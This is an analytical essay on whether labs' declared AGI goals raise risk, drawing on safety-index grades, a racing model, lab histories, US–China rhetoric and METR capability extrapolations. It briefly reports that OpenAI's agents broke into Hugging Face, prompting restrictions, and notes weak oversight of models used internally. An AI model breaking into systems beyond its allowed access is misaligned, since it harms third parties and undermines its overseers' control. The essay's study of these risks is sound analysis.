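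### What the companies' safety records show

If expecting AGI makes companies more careful, their safety practices should reflect that. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough check. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and questionnaire answers from the five companies that replied. Each expert graded the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades, counting a C as 2 points, a B as 3 and an A as 4.

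The area most relevant here, "existential safety", concerns preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Its four indicators are whether the company has published a credible strategy, how it monitors and controls AI used internally, what safety research it publishes, and how it supports outside safety researchers.

| Company | Overall score | Grade for existential safety | Has published its own safety framework | Answered the questionnaire |
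|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | F | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | No |

The experts judged that even the three best companies had "no explicit safety strategy." Those three did better than the rest because of their safety research and support for outside researchers. Little had changed since the previous edition, in which no company scored above a D for existential risk, according to The Independent.

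Mistral, whose chief executive has said he does not believe in AGI, came last with a score of 0.33, while the other eight companies averaged 1.39. The difference in goals may not explain this gap, because Mistral differs from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind in many other ways. *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story published by NDTV, notes that Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify.

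DeepSeek makes a better comparison. It also releases its models openly, has published no safety framework of its own and did not answer the questionnaire, but it has declared AGI as its goal. It scored 0.47, so the gap shrinks from 1.06 points to 0.14. The two companies got the same grade in five of the six areas. The exception was "current harms", which covers things like performance on safety tests and reported incidents, not planning for AGI. Anthropic scored more than two points higher than DeepSeek, although both are trying to build something that most people would call AGI. On this evidence, you can tell very little about how careful a company is from whether it wants AGI.

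Comparing one pair of companies can't establish whether the goal itself raises risk, and the index wasn't designed to test this. The Future of Life Institute assumes that every company it assesses, including Mistral, aims to develop AGI or superintelligence, so the index has no comparison group. Mistral told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach. The experts also had to rely heavily on what companies disclose, so it is hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one.

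The grades also depend on the choice of indicators. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company whose declared goal is superintelligence could hardly sign it, so the goal itself can lower the company's grade. More importantly, the grades measure safety practices, not the danger that remains after them, so a lab can get the better grade and still be riskier, as Alder would in the earlier example.

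The top companies' high scores don't prove that the goal makes companies careful, either. People who worry about AGI may found a lab both to build it and to make it safe, as the founders of Anthropic did. Their worry would then explain the goal and the safety work. If Birch adopted the same goal without the worry, it might end up like xAI, which came seventh and where the experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

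An older survey shows that we may learn little from good intentions. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society to rate their agreement with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. Fifty-one replied, and on average 85% of them agreed with each statement. Almost all supported assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities and third-party model audits.

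People who worked at the labs agreed most strongly, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. This fits the claim that those who expect AGI take safety more seriously. But the researchers chose whom to invite, and lab employees willing to answer a survey on safety may care about it more than their colleagues do. Agreeing that a company should do something also requires no sacrifice from an employee.

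Companies have not kept up with that agreement. In 2023 no respondent disagreed that labs should publish a strategy for making AI do what people intend, and 98% supported third-party audits. Three years later, the Future of Life Institute's experts found no explicit safety strategy even at the best companies and almost no truly independent review of safety tests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their AI became too dangerous, and some of them made any pause depend on what their competitors did.

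The survey of AGI labs supports the sceptics about the goal, because the stated goal turned out to be a poor way of deciding which companies mattered. Schuett and colleagues defined an AGI lab as an organisation with the stated goal of building AGI, but they also included Microsoft and Meta because they did similar research. They added that most of the 50 practices would suit any developer of increasingly general AI.

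A company can attract scrutiny without declaring AGI as its goal. The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly by how capable their models were and whether they were still investing in new ones, and it included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It graded Mistral, the only European company on the list, in the same way as the others, although Mistral does not declare the goal. A declaration shows what a company intends, which helps anyone deciding what to ask it, but it is less useful as a guide to conduct. The institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring public messages that did not match their companies' commercial behaviour or positions on legislation.

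### Where customers don't decide

Demand from paying customers would produce most of the supposed effects of the goal anyway, so they don't show that the goal itself raises risk. The most likely exception is the work a lab does for itself. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system would combine autonomy and intelligence in AI research, where the combination matters most because the system could help build its own successor. Anthropic's prospectus lists the same kind of work as a risk.

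Profit explains part of this. Birch would also use AI to write code and run experiments, because faster research means better products. Chipmakers have long used computers to design new ones, and nobody thought they were trying to remove humans from the process. But Birch could stop when further automation would lose more money through mistakes than it earned. It would have no reason to pursue a fully automated researcher for its own sake, or to set a date for one. A lab that wants AGI or superintelligence has such a reason, because automated research may be the quickest way to get there.

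Outsiders have the least information about this part of a lab's work. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that companies paid too little attention to the risks of using new models internally. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal use, and it said that outsiders finished testing after a period of broad use within the company. A model could therefore help with research before any outside tester had completed an assessment. The checks that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow AI down in hospitals and banks would not yet apply.

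This effect is narrower than the one Aguirre describes, and the evidence for it is still thin. A target shows what a company intends, but not how much more risk it will accept to get there. There is no lab with OpenAI's resources but without its goal to compare it with, and an ambitious profit-seeking company might set a similar target to impress investors. A legislator's adviser could learn more by asking each lab which research decisions its AI can already make without human approval, and whether the lab would automate further even if customers gained nothing from it. If a lab answered yes to the second question, only its goal could explain the risk it was taking on.

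## Whether declared goals make companies race

A lab may take fewer precautions if it believes a rival is about to reach AGI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of such a race, in which teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still end up risking one.

### The racing model

Each of n teams has a random capability, c, between zero and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

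A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at complete safety (s = 1), so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, which is 1 here, so the team gains 0.01. But it also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The cut leaves the team better off overall, and the other team has the same incentive. Both keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.5, where winning is worth half as much and the gain and loss from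 a further cut would both be 0.005. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and both teams are worse off than if neither had made any cuts.

Setting the gain equal to the cost gives the general formula when nobody knows anyone's capability:

s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose from its own recklessness. Halving the enmity between two teams eliminates the risk. So does doubling µ, which makes skill matter more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety.

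The most surprising result concerns what the teams know. These are the chances of disaster for two teams when µ = 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team only needs to go fast enough to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, so a closer race is more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk. Adding teams can then reduce the danger if µ is high, because a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

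### What an announcement changes

Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of success at 1, so their model can represent a bigger prize only as greater enmity (e). If a company announces that it is building AGI, a rival may conclude that whoever gets there first will keep a lasting advantage, which makes coming second look worse. When capabilities are public and e rises from 0.5 to 1 for both companies, the model's chance of disaster rises from 42% to 67%. An announcement can also persuade someone else to enter the race, which raises the number of competitors (n).

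However, the model's result about information concerns capability, whereas announcing a goal reveals intentions. The model therefore gives little reason to keep goals secret. It is more relevant to benchmark scores and progress reports, which show rivals how close they are.

A declaration could even lower enmity. The assist clause in OpenAI's Charter, which the company has since dropped from its principles, amounted to a promise to value a careful rival's success nearly as much as its own. If rivals had believed it and made the same promise, enmity (e) would have been close to zero.

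Nobody has measured µ or e for real labs, so the percentages illustrate the direction of each effect, not the size of any real risk. The model also has a finish line, but no regulator and no accidents along the way that the teams could learn from.

### Two replies

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, accept in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can push safety below the level companies themselves want. But they point out that drug companies also profit from being first and generally don't race to the bottom. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers already make carelessness expensive in that industry.

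What a company gains from being careful depends on what its rival does. Suppose it earns 10 if both are careful, 2 if it alone is careful, 9 if only the rival is careful and 5 if neither is. It expects to earn more by being careful only if it thinks the rival is more than 75% likely to be careful too. If the law makes every careless company pay a penalty of 2, the 9 becomes 7, the 5 becomes 3 and the threshold drops to 25%. The figures are invented, but they show why a modest penalty can change the behaviour of companies that would prefer to be careful. Being open about their intentions also helps, because it gives rivals a reason to trust them. Companies can cooperate on safety in this way and still compete on everything else.

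Askell and colleagues also doubt that AI development must have a finish line. Companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers, and AI development may be an endless contest to stay ahead. In that case, a company that cheats on safety can expect its rivals to retaliate later. A company that believes AGI will end the contest has less reason to fear retaliation. The goal of building AGI can therefore weaken cooperation even if that belief is false.

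Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thinks that talk of a race can itself do harm. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of a race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. He later called the idea of a race between the US and China for lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. In the model's terms, a government that hears its rival talk of domination has reason to raise its own e, even if the rival was only trying to win a subsidy.

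### How the labs came to compete

OpenAI's founding is the best evidence that one group's pursuit of AGI can start another's. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015, according to emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit, Altman told Musk he thought that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In 2017 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk that he and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

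These emails predate the lawsuit, which makes them more reliable than anything the same people said in court, although Altman wanted Musk's support and knew what Musk feared. The emails still fit the model well. The founders thought a DeepMind victory would be very bad, so they started a rival team. Commercial competition explains little of that decision, since general-purpose AI hardly had a market in 2015.

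Anthropic's origin is similar. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Anthropic's founders as researchers who left OpenAI because its pace of progress alarmed them. They responded by starting a competitor that also trains frontier models. That doesn't prove they made matters worse, because a careful lab could raise standards elsewhere, but in the model even a careful newcomer makes the field more crowded.

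In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped this pledge and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what the model predicts when capabilities are public, where the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2.

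The rewrite is strong evidence that competition limits what Anthropic will do alone, but weak evidence that the goal of building AGI makes it race, because a lab would refuse to fall behind whether it feared AGI in less careful hands or feared losing its customers. Competition does not rule out every pause, since OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier development in August 2026 after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

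Some insiders blame the goal of AGI for the race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, said OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed about the danger but believed the company was trying its best. That same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing ahead at all costs absurd. Coxon gave up his job over the matter, so his statement carries more weight than a company's press release. He could see what his colleagues were building, but it was harder for him to tell whether they would have built it for money alone.

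### The China argument

American officials make a similar argument about countries. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Taken literally, that second remark puts enmity at 1 or higher. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims differ from those of the people using it.

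The argument affects companies because it is also a reason not to regulate them. The historian Niall Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. According to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), he thinks the American government leaves the companies' race alone largely because of the race between the superpowers. He concludes that controlling the companies will require an agreement with China.

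There is some evidence that China wants AGI. The leaders of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have all said they want it. In 2017 China's government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and in its latest five-year plan it promises to "explore development paths" for general AI.

The evidence that China's government is racing to build AGI first is much weaker. Transformer notes that AI+, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and is mainly about getting industries to use AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power for a single project. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an essay by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke for The Wire China, adds that most of China's influential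 policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sees little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. It also points out that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell China some advanced chips, which would be odd if the US government believed it was in a decisive race.

These sources are less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work. Transformer also discloses that its main funder has supported groups working on AI risk. Most of the evidence is public, so it would not reveal a secret programme. But the documents and investment figures are a better guide to China's priorities than warnings from American companies, which have often had a commercial interest in making them. Transformer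 cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI would need billions from the government to match it, which one official later concluded was a sales pitch.

Bessent may still be right that China wouldn't pause, since it could continue because AI is useful to its economy, even if it isn't racing. But his conclusion also requires that a pause would let China overtake the US, and that this would be worse than the risks of continuing. If China is mainly trying to spread existing AI through its factories, it is less likely to overtake the US at the frontier while US companies take time over safety. The claim that China wouldn't pause is therefore a better argument for seeking an agreement and monitoring what China builds than for rejecting safety rules in the US.

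In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best safety argument for racing. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make superintelligence safe. The model supports his argument about leads. Rendall and colleagues answer that he assumed China would not attack first and the US would choose to use its lead for safety. Hegseth's remark gives some reason to doubt the second assumption. Pursuing a lead could also provoke the race that Aschenbrenner wanted to win, because China may feel compelled to join if American officials keep describing one. So far the evidence for this is mostly anecdotal. At a Shanghai conference in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the US plan to win the AI race had made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

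### How much of the racing comes from the goal

The goal of building AGI was the main reason the race started, but it probably matters much less to why the race continues. Without that goal, OpenAI might not have been founded in 2015, and Anthropic was started by people who left OpenAI. Today, customer demand would keep up most of the pressure to release better models quickly, even if every lab gave up on AGI.

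The model suggests that the goal might add less to the danger as more teams join the race, even though the overall danger rises. Suppose that enmity is 0.6 from commercial rivalry alone and 0.9 when teams also believe in AGI, that µ is 1, and that nobody knows any team's capability. With two teams, the belief increases the chance of disaster from 17% to 44%, a difference of 28 points before rounding. With five teams, it increases the chance from 67% to 78%, or 11 points.

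The goal still adds a reason to fear second place. A software company can do well as the second-largest in its market, but a lab that expects the winner to decide humanity's future can't be as relaxed about losing. Newport, in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, argues that people who think this way care less about the damage they do in the meantime. The effect should be strongest in automated AI research, where a small lead might grow into a large one.

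The idea that labs are trapped in a race would be easier to believe if they supported rules that slowed all of them equally, since no lab would fall behind the others under such rules. Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, points out that OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states. The company may have objected to particular bills or to having different laws in different states. But if a lab opposes every workable version of a common rule, it can't blame its rivals for how fast it moves.

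## Extrapolating capability trends, and where extrapolation fails

How much a race matters depends partly on how close the labs are to AGI. People often judge this by measuring what AI models can do, plotting the results over several years and extending the line. The best-known example comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

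### How METR measures a time horizon

No single test was both easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025, so METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) combined three sets of tasks, most of them in software. It put them on one scale by timing people with the right expertise. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the simplest 66 tasks took software developers between 1 and 30 seconds, while experts had eight hours to make what progress they could on tasks in the hardest set. METR then had AI models attempt the same tasks and found that the time a task takes people strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

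For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from almost certain success on very short tasks to almost certain failure on very long ones. If h is the 50% time horizon, t is the length of a task and k sets how steeply success falls off, then:

odds of success = (h / t)^k

When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd puts its 80% horizon at only about one hour. These two figures make k about 0.56, so the curve predicts that the model would complete 65% of four-hour tasks and 32% of 48-hour tasks. Someone who gives the model a 12-hour task can therefore expect it to succeed only about half the time. The 12 hours refers to how long the task would take a human, not how long the model works.

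### The latest values

METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours". It could not give a more exact figure because it considered its tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives the model's 80% horizon as four hours.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is rounded and second-hand, and it comes from different tasks than the figure for Mythos, so a growth rate calculated from the two would be unreliable.

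Sources give four different doubling times. METR's original estimate was about seven months, based on models released since 2019. A January 2026 revision gave 89 days for models released since 2024. Later accounts usually give four months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. The estimates differ mostly because they cover different years, and progress sped up around 2024. Anyone who prefers seven months today has to argue that the faster years were an exception.

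### Extending the line to a year of work

Suppose the milestone is a task that would take one person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from 16 hours, seven doublings give 2,048 hours, so the date depends on how long those doublings take. The last row instead starts from 40 hours, one working week, for Astra at its release in September 2026.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Doublings needed | 2,000 hours reached |
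|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 89 days | 7 | Late 2027 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 4 months | 7 | Mid-2028 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 7 months | 7 | Spring 2030 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 3.6 months | 5.6 | Spring 2028 |

These dates are for 50% success. If a customer needs 80%, the extrapolation starts from Mythos's four hours, nine doublings short of 2,000 hours. At four months per doubling, the date moves from mid-2028 to spring 2029.

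The table also assumes that every doubling takes as long as the one before. Todd reports that many people expect the doublings to get faster, because a system that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A reader of his post objected that a junior programmer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily guide a large project for a year. With a starting doubling time of four months, the work-year milestone would arrive around the end of 2027 if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and in spring 2029 if each took 10% more.

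A correct extrapolation would show when AI could complete half of a set of year-long tasks like METR's, which come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer. Most jobs include few tasks of that kind, so the extrapolation would not give a date for AGI. The forecast also depends on nobody deliberately slowing development and on money, chips and electricity continuing to arrive at the necessary rate.

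### How far to trust the measurements

The values for individual models are very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which alone makes a projected date uncertain by 15 months if the doubling time is four months.

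The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people who had tried a task and failed, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a four-month doubling time, a shift of that size moves the projected date by about five months, while using a seven-month doubling time instead moves it by almost two years.

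If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, this could bias the doubling time too, because those tasks would look shorter than they are compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in an analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that making a task ten times longer adds the same amount of difficulty whatever its starting length. Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the apparent progress between 2 and 30 minutes may therefore be due to the way METR's scale measures difficulty rather than to better models. This explains little of the growth since early 2025, because the best models had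 passed 30 minutes by then, and above that length Fithian's curve is close to METR's assumption.

The choice of tasks is harder to correct for. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. METR's tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other people or AI agents, seldom require a model to use a scarce resource sparingly, and seldom penalise mistakes. Witkin also objects that the people METR timed were a small and unrepresentative group.

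METR has begun to address the first of these differences. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added open-ended tasks that require judgement for the November update. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The chart shows a large and steady improvement at checkable work, so Witkin goes too far in saying that we learn almost nothing from it. But a legislator can't assume that judgement is improving at the same rate.

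### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A broader measure would depend less on one organisation's choice of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines 37 benchmarks into one score per model. A method from educational testing estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so models that took different tests can share a scale, provided that enough of the tests overlap. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150.

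*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that, according to Epoch, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's figures. This agreement only partly supports the estimate, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

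Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. To avoid rewarding curves that merely matched the past, it fitted each one to the early data only, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

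Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines fitted these best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. On WeirdML, where a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures mainly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers to such problems, so labs can train models on them by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the correct ones are rewarded.

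This is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but it doesn't show how to extend the trend. Several of the accelerating curves fitted almost as well as the best one, and their forecasts differ little over six months but enormously over three years. *General capability* (Gregory Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic doubt that nobody has shown the points on an AI index to be equal in size all along the scale, as a thermometer's degrees are. Whether progress looks straight or curved therefore depends partly on the measure. An adviser can avoid some of this trouble by forecasting something concrete, such as the success rate on a defined kind of work.

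### Naam's objection from real research work

Naam argues that both METR's chart and the ECI badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own researchers use AI, and finds a time horizon at 80% success of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. When he converts the ECI scores of the same companies' models into METR horizons, he gets roughly six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long, and nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long. By his figures, the original *AI 2027* scenario, which members of the AI Futures Project published in 2025, overstated the time horizon by a factor of more than 100.

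Naam anticipates the objection that METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the problem. METR estimated that someone who knows the field may be up to ten times faster, but Naam answers that his gaps are much larger than that. He also accepts that steady exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in seven doublings, so his more important claim is that growth has been slower too. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* implied.

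OpenAI published the underlying data in two posts. The first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), covered January to July. An AI classifier judged whether agents had done what researchers asked and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The second, published in November under the same main title, gave success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own.

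| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

One can put these numbers into METR's formula by treating each group as a single task at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours). The 50% horizon then rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, which would be a doubling every year and a half, because agents' failures on the shorter tasks persisted even as they got much better at the long ones. This calculation is rough, since it uses only two data points for each month and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, it suggests that the slow growth Naam finds depends heavily on his choice of 80%.

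Ambiguous requests could produce this pattern. If 15% of requests were so unclear, or depended on such faulty tools, that no agent could fulfil them, a model would have to complete 59% of the feasible requests to succeed at 50% of all requests, and 94% to succeed at 80%. If more than 20% were impossible, no improvement in the model could produce an 80% horizon. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for this and says that his conclusions barely change. He did not adjust his Google figure, and Google has published data for only one period, so no growth rate can be calculated.

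Task selection can distort the trend in either direction. In November OpenAI reported success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers split their requests evenly between the two, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If researchers became more ambitious and raised the coding share to 70%, the rate would fall to 41% without any change in the model. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed what they delegate. Researchers may also have learned to avoid requests that agents handle badly, which would make the agents look better than they are.

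The months Naam compares were also unusual. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure on 20 July and restored it with many new restrictions. From 7 August, researchers could run Astra only in more secure environments. These measures may have made agents less successful or kept researchers from using the best model for some of the work, although OpenAI does not say so.

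Naam is right that a METR horizon overstates the work someone can hand to an AI agent and leave unsupervised. If the tenfold allowance for people who know the field is correct, a gap of three to four times remains, which is about seven or eight months of progress at four months per doubling. His case for slow growth is weaker, but the forecast depends heavily on it. Going from 16 minutes in October 2026 to a 40-hour week takes just over seven doublings. At four months per doubling, AI would do a week of real research with 80% reliability by early 2029. At a year and a half per doubling, the figure from the rough calculation, it would take until about 2038. A regulator could cheaply narrow the range between these dates by requiring labs to rerun a fixed sample of real tasks on each new model. Anthropic in particular has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

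### Whether the inputs can keep growing

A capability trend will continue only if the things that cause it do. Parker Whitfill and colleagues found that computing power for AI had grown three- to fourfold a year, and that time horizons had grown at about the same rate. Todd writes that the price of computing has usually fallen by around 30% a year. If computing power grows 3.5-fold each year while its price falls by 30%, spending must grow about 2.5-fold a year. A company that spent $10 billion in 2026 would then need to spend about $360 billion in 2030.

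So far revenue has grown fast enough to make this plausible. Todd calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But he also found that the price of computing had risen by 30% in four months, the first sharp increase. If such increases became normal, the same money would buy much less progress.

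Electricity supply is harder to expand than a budget, because power stations and grid connections take years to build. A lab that uses one gigawatt in 2026, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would need 39 gigawatts in 2030 if its computing power grew 3.5-fold a year and its chips did 40% more work per watt each year. Software improvements could reduce that need, and a lab can spread its computing over many sites, but neither would sustain this growth for long.

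Training data may become a constraint as tasks get longer. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check an answer within minutes. If a model chooses a research direction, it may take months to tell whether the choice was good, so developers get few examples to train on. This would slow progress most on the work that METR's original tasks left out.

The strongest reason to expect slower growth soon is that part of the recent acceleration may have been a one-off. Suppose a lab devotes 1% of its training computing to reinforcement learning. Increasing that amount tenfold raises the total by only 9%. A second tenfold increase brings the total to about twice the original, and a third brings it to 11 times. Labs could therefore improve models quickly with little extra computing while reinforcement learning was a small part of training, but they can't repeat that step once it is a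 large part.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and computing power, stresses the cost of running models. He argues that much of the recent progress came from letting models do more computation for each answer. A company pays for training once per model, but it pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model. Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. His argument gets some support from spending at OpenAI, where the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August. However, researchers were also running more agents at once, so the increase doesn't show that each task had become more expensive.

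METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown so far. METR also examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR said it had no confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the review. Neither finding contradicts Ord, since the slowdown Ord describes would begin in 2027.

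The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its size. Suppose that horizons have doubled every four months since Mythos. If that pace continues, AI reaches the 2,000-hour task in mid-2028. If the doubling time returns to seven months at the start of 2027, the date moves to autumn 2029. If it returns to seven months at the start of 2028, when the task is less than two doublings away, the date moves only to late 2028.

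## Judging whether AI is speeding up AI research

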